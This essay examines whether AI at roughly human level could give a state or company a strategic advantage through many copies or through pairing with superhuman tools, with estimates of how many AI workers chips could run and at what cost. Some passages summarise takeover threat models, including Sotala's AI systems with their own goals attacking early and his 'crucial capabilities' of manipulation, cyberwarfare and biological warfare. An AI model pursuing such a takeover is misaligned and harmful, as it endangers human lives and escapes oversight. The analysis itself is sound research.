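# Strategic Advantage from AI without Superhuman General Intelligence

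## What is meant by strategic advantage without superhuman general intelligence?

A state, a company or a smaller group has a strategic advantage when its lead in capabilities or resources lets it get its way even when rivals resist. Writers on artificial intelligence have mostly tied very large strategic advantages to superintelligence, meaning a single system far better than the best people in nearly all cognitive fields. In the usual scenario, someone builds such a system, and the system or its owner overpowers everyone else.

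A less familiar possibility is that AI could give its owner a large lead without being superintelligent. AI that does most cognitive work about as well as a competent professional might be enough, if the owner could run enough of it or let it direct special-purpose tools that each beat any human at one task. Whether that could work depends partly on how large a lead is meant and partly on what counts as superintelligence.

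### How large a lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most demanding definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), where a decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The closest historical case is probably the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Pimpale recalls in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that senior American officers argued for a preventive war in those years, and that Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll.

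People still disagree about whether the American monopoly on the atomic bomb was decisive. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant thought that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities early. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a huge part of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Bostrom's standard for a decisive advantage is very high if sole possession of the atomic bomb does not clearly meet it.

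Pimpale finds the definition too vague to apply and proposes a practical test instead. An actor has a decisive advantage if it has the ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues developing. Bostrom, by contrast, separates having the advantage from being willing to use it. Under Pimpale's test, the same weapon can therefore be decisive for one actor but useless to another. A terrorist group might be willing to use a pathogen that kills 99 per cent of humanity, while a democracy would not. The test also allows for domination without war. An enforceable treaty that put advanced AI into one joint project would give a decisive advantage to whichever countries led the project.

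*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) proposed a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is a lead "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Catastrophic here means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million deaths or more. Sotala wanted the term because an AI system with its own goals might act before it was sure of winning. If several such systems exist, each has a reason to act when its odds are best, even if they are poor, because waiting gives another system time to act first. Such an attempt could kill hundreds of millions of people even if it failed.

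The lower bar matters a great deal for human-level AI. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that domination may require being safe from every present and future attack. That is much harder than being able to destroy things, which does not take superhuman intelligence. In Sotala's example, whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. Someone who asked only whether human-level AI could gain a decisive advantage could reasonably answer "probably not" and miss most of what would worry a government.

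The two definitions are not quite comparable, though, because Bostrom's is about control and Sotala's is about harm. A sect with a deadly pathogen might have a major strategic advantage by Sotala's definition and still be unable to govern a village. A country whose economy pulled far ahead of its neighbours' might dictate terms to them for a generation without putting ten million lives at risk. That country would have a strategic advantage in the ordinary sense of being able to get its way, and such cases belong in this inquiry too.

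### Where superintelligence begins

*Superintelligence 5*, another post from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It does best on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, roughly as people do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thinks that each form could eventually build the other two, so all three could eventually reach the same capabilities, though they differ in what they can do directly.

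Speeding up a group's members has different effects from adding more members. The reading-group post gives the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one.

If a million copies of an AI system each worked about as well as a competent professional and ran several times faster than a person, no single copy would be superhuman at anything except speed. Together, though, they may well meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence: a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. On that reading, a case described as "strategic advantage without superintelligence" could still involve a superintelligence made up of these copies.

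Comparing groups with individuals creates a further problem, because by that standard superintelligence has existed for centuries. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which can treat more kinds of illness than any one person in it could. A participant in the reading group observed that Wal-Mart and South Korea are far more general, and far better able to achieve goals, than any living human, yet neither is likely to become invincible soon. Bostrom seems to avoid this problem by comparing a new collective with existing ones. But that threshold rises whenever companies and governments get better at their work, and another participant reasonably asked why anything special should happen at a moving threshold.

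Superhuman general intelligence is more cleanly defined by what a single system can do. If one running copy, given as much time as an expert would take, is not far better than the best people in nearly all fields, then running a million copies does not make it a superhuman general intelligence. This definition treats speed as increasing the amount of work a system does, not the quality. Readers who prefer Bostrom's wording could fairly call the million copies a superintelligence and say the argument is about one of his three forms, but the label doesn't change what the copies could do.

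The line does track a practical difference in what an actor has to obtain. Running more copies requires chips and electricity, while a quality of thought that no human has requires a research advance that may not come. The line also excludes the case where the million copies spend their time on AI research and produce a system that is superhuman across the board, since what followed would be the usual superintelligence scenario.

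### Two routes

The replication route means gaining an advantage by running very many copies of human-level AI. Suppose a company has a system that keeps accounts, drafts contracts and writes software as well as a decent employee. A human accountant takes years to train, but each extra copy of the system, even the ten-thousandth, needs only spare computing power. The company could therefore enter a dozen industries at once without hiring for any of them. The size of the advantage depends on how many copies anyone could afford to run.

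Barnett and Scher (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state a version of this idea in one sentence of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The passage concerns a hypothetical US government project that races to dominate AI. By default, such a project would automate AI research, which they consider extremely dangerous, so they ask what safer uses of AI might give it a lead. Their example is AI that can directly replace human workers, which could give its developer "a large economic advantage over other actors without pushing AI capabilities higher". The project might then turn that advantage into stable control. They oppose the whole strategy and offer no calculation, and the sentence appears in a catalogue of about 400 research questions. The passage is good evidence that people who worry about superintelligence take this route seriously enough to want it studied,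 but not that it would work.

The coupling route means gaining an advantage by letting a general system direct tools that are superhuman in one field. For example, a general system with the skills of an ordinary research manager, able to read papers, plan experiments and write to suppliers, could use a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist can. Neither is a superintelligence, but together they might find drugs, or poisons, sooner than a rival's laboratories. Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of separate services is closely related.

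Sotala's "crucial capabilities" are the closest idea in the older literature. He considers an AI that has only the abilities needed to take over the world and could be mediocre at everything else. His candidates for these abilities are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Sotala uses the idea to answer people who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence is not a single quantity. He replies that even if they are right about intelligence, an AI needs to lead only on the dimensions that matter. He places the exceptional ability inside one system, whereas the coupling route places it in a separate tool, which leaves open how well an average mind can use that tool.

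### What "human-level" has to cover

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually means AI at about human level, but people use the term for very different things. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sorts the meanings into four thresholds. The last column below, on what each threshold would do for the two routes, is an inference and not part of their scheme.

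| Threshold | AI matches or exceeds people at | What it would open |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Developing AI itself | Replication of AI researchers, and not much else |
| Wider science | Everything in research except the hands-on part | Coupling across the sciences; replication of scientists |
| All cognitive work | Office work of every kind, including work that rests on unwritten know-how | Replication across the white-collar economy |
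| All work | Physical labour too, through robots | Replication in factories, on building sites and in armies |

Coupling requires the least from the general system, which only has to choose a sensible problem, run the tool and use the answer. In a single field, a system well below the second threshold might manage that. Replication requires more, because a company whose copies can do nine tasks out of ten still needs people for the tenth, and their speed then limits the company's.

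The order in which AI crosses the thresholds therefore matters. Negele and colleagues suggest that AI might automate AI research first, then the rest of science, then most office work and finally physical labour. They argue that an AI capable of Nobel-prize science may be easier to build than one that reliably does mundane office jobs, because science could offer an easier training environment. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is referring to the science threshold when he writes of a "country of geniuses in a datacentre" that squeezes years of progress into months. Other researchers doubt that most of the economic value lies in science, and treat the automation of cognitive work in general as the more important threshold. If Negele and colleagues are right about the order, coupling becomes available some time before replication across a whole economy does.

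Real systems do not progress through these steps evenly. Negele and colleagues, whose review closed in November 2025, found models that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, ranked among the world's best competitive programmers and outscored doctors on certain diagnostic benchmarks. Models of the same generation invented facts, failed to notice a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo and could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Researchers call this unevenness a "jagged frontier", with high ability where data are clean, plentiful and machine-readable, and low ability where the work needs experience or common sense. The strongest abilities have improved a lot since the review. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Negele and colleagues cited a doubling every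 seven months, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May 2026 METR's chart reached sixteen hours, beyond which METR does not trust measurements from its current tasks. Some of the failures of 2025 have presumably been fixed. Still, a model fails half its attempts at tasks of this length, and replacing a workforce requires much higher reliability. Coupling suits uneven abilities better, since it lets a tool do the part that has to be exceptional.

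### From capability to power

Strategic advantage depends on what rivals have. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the Effective Altruism Forum entry. Sotala makes the same point about biological weapons, whose danger depends on the world's defences. An AI workforce gives its owner an advantage over a competitor only if it is larger, better or acquired earlier.

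An actor with more capable AI must also convert that lead into wealth, military force or political control. Barnett and Scher list this conversion as a separate challenge from building the AI and staying ahead, and they describe several ways it could fail even for an actor with a superintelligence. A rival's nuclear forces might survive a first strike and remain a deterrent. Adversaries might sabotage the decisive technology or go to war to prevent it. The measures needed for control might be too invasive for any government to get away with. Pimpale adds that new weapons take energy, physical experiments and time to develop, that armed forces struggle to absorb them, and that secrets leak. These obstacles are at least as large for an actor whose AI only matches human professionals.

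Negele and colleagues see two main ways to turn AGI into strategic advantage, economic growth and military strength, and they regard neither as inevitable. They also describe a less overt form of leverage, in which a country that makes AGI could shape the growth of countries that depend on it by deciding who gets access and on what terms. This doesn't require defeating anyone, and it seems a more natural fit for human-level AI than world domination does.

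In the discussion under Katja Grace's post, one participant cited an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world economically. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output (ten trillion dollars), and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to lose its assets to someone with an army than to start taking other people's without serious repercussions. Budgets have grown since 2014, so a leading company now needs a smaller multiplier, but his point about armies does not depend on the budget. It applies more strongly to companies than to states, because no higher authority can confiscate an AI workforce that a government owns, though the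 government still has to contend with other governments.

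## How many human-level AI workers could be run, and at what cost?

Every estimate of how many AI workers someone could run divides the available computing power by the computing power one worker uses. Analysts know the first quantity fairly well, because chips are expensive and spending on them shows up in company accounts. They are mostly guessing at the second, which depends on what counts as a day's work. Estimates for one company in the autumn of 2025 range from 100,000 workers to 80 million, depending on the method.

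### Copies from the training run

Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and other forecasters start from the fact that training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Whoever has just trained a human-level system must therefore have the hardware to run a great many copies.

A language model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. A model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) needs roughly 6N arithmetic operations for each token in training, and roughly 2N for each token that it later generates. If training covers D tokens in T seconds, the same machines can afterwards generate 3D/T tokens a second. The size of the model cancels out. If one worker produces r tokens a second, then

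number of copies = 3D / (T × r)

Davidson made this kind of calculation for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. His assumptions amount to about 10 trillion tokens of training data, a training run of 115 days and a working speed of 10 tokens a second, which gives 300,000 copies. If each new generation trains on ten times as much data in the same time, the number of copies grows tenfold, to 3 million and then 30 million. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, estimated perhaps 100 million human equivalents by assuming that efficiency gains would hold the cost of a token steady while models improved. Similar reasoning underlies Amodei's "country of geniuses", which would consist of millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

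An obvious weakness of the formula is r, which counts 10 tokens a second as one worker, whatever the tokens are for. Current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a system that needs a hundred times as many tokens for each task yields a hundredth of the workers. The formula also assumes that chips run as efficiently when serving a model as when training it, but they are usually less efficient at serving. On the other hand, it undercounts workers by ignoring chips outside the training cluster, including those the owner already uses to serve customers or could rent.

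### Brains and tokens

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, asked how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy on tasks that AI could already do. Epoch used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. About 44 per cent of that, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, went to running models. Epoch assumed that chips serving users reach 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed, which gives about 10²⁵ operations a day.

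Epoch then converted operations into tokens. It guessed that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, used 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, which takes 100 to 600 billion operations. That gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch checked this against usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus 25% for business customers, the total is about 20 trillion tokens. Epoch combined the two calculations and settled on a median of 19 trillion. This is probably roughly right, since Google reported a similar volume of about 35 trillion tokens a day across its models in July 2025.

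Everything then hangs on how much one worker uses.

| What one worker uses in a day | Workers on OpenAI's hardware |
|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens, from the speed of human thought | 80 million |
| 0.8 to 8 million tokens, from GPT-5's use on software tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
| The operations of a human brain over 24 hours | About 100,000 |

The first row assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute for eight hours, and that a token of GPT-5's output is worth as much as a token of human thought. The second row uses METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. The second measure is better because it is based on finished work, but it covers only programming and similar jobs. In translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than the thinking-speed figure suggests. Epoch combined the two token measures and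 published a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The brain method assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and divides the total operations available per day by the number a brain would perform in a day. Epoch included this method because earlier forecasts often used it. Epoch describes the result as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, although the two published figures differ by a factor of 70. Part of the gap arises because the method counts brains as working 24 hours a day, while an employee works eight. Correcting for this would raise the brain method's estimate from 100,000 to about 350,000.

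The rest of the gap exists because GPT-5 did a day's work on METR's tasks with somewhere between 20 and 1,000 times fewer operations than a brain is thought to perform in a day. But the brain estimate covers everything a person can do, including seeing, moving and learning a job over months, while the token method counts only what GPT-5 could already do. Nobody knows whether the missing abilities will need brain-like amounts of computation. If they do, 100,000 is the better estimate.

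Seven million AI workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, and several hundred times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch counted at the leading AI laboratories. They would also equal at most about 1% of the world's workers. Epoch concluded that OpenAI's 2025 hardware could not have driven explosive economic growth even if AI could fully replace human workers, but that the same number of AI workers might have mattered a great deal if concentrated on AI research.

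01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the whole world's hardware could run 6.8 million digital employees. This figure is much lower than the first estimate largely because it counts running systems, each of which the blog credits with 10 to 100 times a person's output in code and documents. The total is therefore 68 million to 680 million human equivalents. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If all of them had run GPT-5 at Epoch's median rate, they would have been equivalent to about 220 million workers, which is within the blog's range.

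### What the chips of 2027 could run

Epoch's more recent estimate starts from how much memory chips have rather than how much arithmetic they can do. An agent, a model that works on a long task by itself, accumulates a history of files read, commands run and results received. The chips keep this history in memory so that the model doesn't have to reprocess it at every step. A longer history takes up more memory, so each chip can serve fewer agents at once.

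Most of what agents process today is such old material. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. By August 2026, agents there were using an average of 7.3 trillion tokens a day, against 1.4 trillion for people, and more than 85 per cent of the agents' tokens came from stored prompts. Without the stored tokens, agent usage on this one platform equals that of fewer than 4.6 million workers at Epoch's rate of 240,000 tokens a day each. Including them would raise the figure to 30 million.

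*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run at once, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. It starts with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits production of AI chips, for 2025 to 2027. It converts these shipments into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip could serve. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents on the most capable models.

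The number of agents that could be run depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, lists 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5, the most demanding of five models, and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model. An owner could choose to run fewer, abler agents or at least 30 times as many less able ones.

Li and Bye also convert agents into an equivalent number of full-time employees. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40, so an agent that runs nonstop supplies the hours of 4.2 people. The frontier range then comes to roughly 140 to 700 million full-time workers, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Because this conversion counts hours rather than work done, the results are not directly comparable with the 2025 figure of 7 million, which Epoch derived from the amount of work. An agent may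 take ten minutes to do what takes a person a morning, or spend all night on a mistake.

They also assume that every chip shipped goes into service and runs agents. In practice, training takes a large share, and delays in building data centres could leave chips unused. Modelled capacity can also overstate what chips deliver. In later research for Epoch, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated how many agent requests the world's AI chips could handle at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a November 2026 article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the test workload as requests that each carry 262,000 tokens of stored history and about 1,000 new ones. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, capacity for this work grew 4.6 times, with a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1, while peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6 times. When Epoch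 checked its model against a real system, Kimi K3 on GB300 chips, the measured throughput was about half the predicted figure.

That growth rate probably won't last. Much of it came from the switch from Nvidia's Hopper chips to the Blackwell generation, which by mid-2026 supplied about 73 per cent of the world's capacity for running agents. A GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as the older H200, but Epoch expects the next step, to the Vera Rubin platform, to multiply capacity by only about 2.2. Growth was still very fast in the second quarter of 2026, when the chips sold added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier.

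AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read 2025 scenario, makes the boldest forecast for a single company. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 per cent of its hardware to run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed. That equals the thinking time of 50 million people working around the clock. The hardware projection looks plausible enough. The forecast has the world's stock rising from 10 million to 100 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025; another two years at that pace would take it from 15 million to 135 million. The amount of hardware needed per copy is speculative. The forecast assumes large algorithmic savings during 2027 and specialised chips, and its copies are superintelligent, so the number of copies is at best a loose guide to the size of a human-level workforce.

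### What a worker costs

In 2025, GPT-5 cost about $10 per million output tokens. Epoch AI calculated that, at 100,000 to a million tokens per task, it could do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, while the engineer might earn $50 to $100. On the tasks that GPT-5 could do, an AI worker that matched a person's output over an eight-hour day therefore cost $8 to $80.

The best agents of 2026 cost more to run. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the projected hardware did paid work at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing that revenue by the agent-hours involved gives a price of roughly $9 to $90 an hour, depending on which ends of the revenue and agent-hour ranges are paired. In one reported case, Anthropic spent about $22 an hour on each automated researcher in an alignment experiment, which is near the lower end of that price range.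 An hour of a frontier agent's work therefore costs about as much as an hour of a skilled employee's work in a rich country. Whether the agent is good value depends on how much it finishes in that hour.

The price of a fixed level of AI ability is falling rapidly. In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch examined five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at a given date. They counted all the tokens the model used, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many more tokens. From 2023 onwards, the cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. Stewart notes that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing, measured on a logarithmic scale.

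Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the study, gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could answer 81 per cent of a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for four hundredths of a cent per question, some 725 times less. The price of achieving a given score falls fastest at first, by 66 per cent a quarter when the score first becomes possible and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Emberson suggest, but have not tested, that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors arrive.

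These results have limitations. Companies may train models for the tests in the study, and a good score on science questions doesn't show that a model can do useful work. Real customers also don't switch to the cheapest model every week. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that used a wider set of tests, including software engineering, found a slower but still rapid decline: the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It also found that running the newest models on the same kinds of tests was becoming 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

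### Would the first human-level workers be few and expensive?

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses that second trend to argue against the large headcounts. Companies now get better results by letting a model compute for longer on each task. If human-level work first becomes possible this way, the first copies might cost more per hour than the people they replace. A company that had just reached human level would then have a few hundred or a few thousand AI workers, rather than the millions estimated with the training-run method.

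Current prices allow a rough test. If a fully human-level worker is two years away, today's frontier agent costs $22 an hour, and the cost of running the best models keeps multiplying by 3 to 18 each year, the first human-level workers would cost between $200 and $7,000 an hour. Anthropic was spending on computing at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That sum would pay for about 200,000 agents working nonstop at $22 an hour, but only about 650 at $7,000. The company's own costs are lower than its prices, so it could run more agents than this, but at the expensive end Ord's objection clearly holds, because 650 professionals working nonstop would not give anyone power over rivals.

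How long that would last depends on how fast costs fall. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch accepts Ord's framework but thinks Ord underestimates the rate of decline, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post on their exchange. If costs fall tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. At Roodman and Emberson's rate, the cost of the $7,000-an-hour worker would fall to about $550 an hour after one year and $42 after two. The same budget would then support around 110,000 agents. Anthropic's spending has also been growing fourfold a year. Two more years of that growth would raise the number of agents to almost 1.8 million but would bring the bill to $640 billion a year, which is hard to imagine one company paying.

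The objection is a good argument against a sudden workforce of millions, but a weak one against a large workforce within a few years. It may also never apply. The agents of 2026 became much more capable without costing thousands of dollars an hour, and the last steps to human level may come from better training instead of longer computation.

Even a short delay could matter a great deal for strategic advantage, because falling prices make human-level workers affordable for rivals as well as for their first owner. The first owner might have such workers to itself only while it can afford very few.

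### Who holds the chips

A single company could use only a fraction of the world's capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that share held through 2027 and they devoted 44 per cent of their computing power to running models, as OpenAI did in 2025, they could together run between 3 million and 23 million frontier agents at once, and each company alone could run fewer.

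OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares of the world's AI computing power may well rise. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world's stock, and that Anthropic's is probably growing faster still. By late 2026 Anthropic's spending on computing was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The US government could in principle obtain a larger share than either company by requisitioning computing power, since about 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

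Most of these chips are already in use. In June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. A laboratory that wanted a million agents for its own plans would have to divert them from paying customers, whose money buys the next chips. Li and Bye see the opposite risk for 2027, a glut of agents. If AI companies' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion by the end of that year, well short of the $2.6 trillion that the projected hardware could earn at current prices with only a fifth of it in paid use. Idle chips would make a private workforce cheap to assemble, but they would also be a sign that people had not found enough useful work for agents.

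### What runs today

Actual deployments are far smaller than the theoretical maximum, but no longer small. Anthropic reports that one of its internal platforms runs about 30,000 agents at once. That is three times the number of people working at all the leading laboratories, according to Epoch's 2025 count, and if the agents never stopped, they would work as many hours a week as 126,000 employees. Outside the laboratories, Tom's Hardware reports that 40 per cent of large organisations in a 2026 McKinsey survey said they were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. In an Epoch and Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed American adults, one in five said AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor.

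The amount of human labour these agents replace varies a lot by task. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, the best agent of early 2026 succeeded 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for people. But according to 01.me, agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps and would probably bring little or no gain in speed on work that involves clicking through menus and waiting for programs to load. An estimate based on how fast a model writes would therefore greatly overstate how many office clerks it could replace.

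In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work and reported that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that led its capabilities index. Enough chips to run tens of millions of frontier agents are on order, but these results suggest that no human-level AI worker exists yet to run on them.

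## What can many copies do that many people cannot?

If a company had an AI system that worked as well as a good employee, running a million copies of it would differ from hiring a million people. Every copy would start with the skills of the best one, and the company could tolerate thousands of failed attempts at a problem. But the copies would tend to make the same mistakes, and even a million of them could not work in parallel on steps that each depend on the one before.

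### The gains from copying

A firm can't duplicate a brilliant human engineer, but it could copy a brilliant AI engineer as often as its chips allow, so the average member of its workforce would be as good as the best. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog essay from Second Thoughts, adds that copying would also reduce delays. Projects often have to wait for the one person who understands some part of the system. If that worker were an AI, a manager could copy it, along with the memories that make it valuable, instead of waiting for it to be free.

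Copying also saves the owner from training each worker separately. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new copies can start with the same context, meaning the instructions and documents a model is given. They can share code and experimental records without years of education. Copying saves less training for skills learned on the job, because today's models mostly pass on experience by writing notes for other copies to read, and they usually don't gain lasting new skills until the next version is trained.

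AI workers can also run faster than people and without rest, but that helps only where the worker sets the pace. Second Thoughts gives the examples of a support agent, who can't talk faster than the customer, and a crane operator, who can't work faster than the crane.

The last claimed gain is a common purpose. According to Second Thoughts, AI workers wouldn't play office politics or cover up problems, provided their developers had aligned them with the goal. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds that they presumably wouldn't leave to found a competitor. In some models of economic growth, this alone would speed up technological progress considerably. It would also help a company protect a lead, since staff who leave take their knowledge with them.

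Second Thoughts guesses that all this might make AI workers several times as productive as equally intelligent people. The guess is modest, though no calculation supports it. Such an advantage over rivals could make a business very successful, but it would be unlikely to give its owner power that others couldn't resist.

### Thousands of cheap attempts

Repeated guessing might give a much larger gain on certain problems. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory consider the search for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break widely used codes. They suppose that half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might at best produce one promising idea a year, for perhaps a million dollars. They estimate that AI could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for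 a few hundred dollars. At that price, an attempt can be worth making even if its chance of success is a tiny fraction of the human team's.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 3,000 attempts have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success. At the Los Alamos prices, those attempts would cost around $1,000. The same number of attempts by human teams would cost $3 billion and take 18,000 mathematician-years. A government might find the money, but it couldn't recruit enough mathematicians.

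Having many copies attempt the same problem works only if someone can easily pick out the few successes from thousands of failures. Factoring is ideal because anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors. Generous and colleagues also mention designing shaped charges (explosives that focus their blast) and finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles. These seem less suitable because the final check requires detonating a charge or testing at sea, unless simulators are accurate enough to replace these tests.

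The 0.1 per cent success rate is also only an illustration. If a thousand attempts cost a few hundred dollars, each costs about 30 cents, which bought some 30,000 tokens at GPT-5's 2025 price. GPT-5 typically used more than three times as many on a task that takes a software engineer an hour. On a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, such short attempts may succeed less than once in a thousand times, or even less than once in a billion. At one in a billion, a 95 per cent chance of success would take 3 billion attempts and nearly a billion dollars.

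The more serious difficulty is that the copies' attempts aren't independent. Copies of one model share their training, so the others are likely to miss an idea that one misses. Suppose a model faces a hundred problems. It has no chance of solving ninety of them, because they lie in its blind spots, and a 1 per cent chance per attempt on each of the other ten. Its average chance is still 0.1 per cent, but 3,000 attempts at each problem would solve about ten of the hundred, rather than the 95 expected if every problem had that average chance. More attempts wouldn't solve any of the ninety in its blind spots.

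Trammell calls this lack of variety a severe limitation of current systems. He writes that a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects further training to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but Generous and colleagues believe AI agents can already explore a far wider range of ideas than a small team of people.

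Both could be right, because Trammell compares the copies with an equal number of people. Thousands of copies could search more widely than six mathematicians but less widely than thousands of mathematicians. The comparison with six is the relevant one for a government worried about its codes, because nobody can hire thousands of mathematicians for a project that will probably fail.

### How far the work divides

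Many jobs divide without difficulty. An accounting firm with ten thousand clients could give each client its own copy, and twice as many copies would serve twice as many clients. Dividing a single job is harder. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the gain when a share p of the job can be split among N workers and the rest has to happen in sequence:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 90 per cent of a job can be split up, a hundred workers finish it about nine times as fast as one. An unlimited number finish it only ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth still takes just as long. Economic forecasts can easily leave out this limit. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, combines hardware and better algorithms into a single quantity called effective compute, and its documentation acknowledges that adding parallel hardware doesn't speed up steps that must happen in sequence.

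Research has a further problem, which is duplication. Trammell observes that a factory with twice the inputs can at least make the same thing twice, but a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Economists often allow for this by counting N researchers as N to the power λ (lambda), where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, a workforce a hundred times as large supplies only ten times the research input. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a value of 0.75 in the formula

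growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology already reached, α is a constant, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The table compares the two values of λ with Amdahl's law for a job that is 90 per cent divisible.

| Workforce multiplied by | Research input, λ = 0.5 | Research input, λ = 0.75 | Speed-up under Amdahl's law |
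|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 32 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 32,000 | 10 |

Under these exponents, a laboratory with ten times as many AI researchers as its competitor would have only about three to six times the research input.

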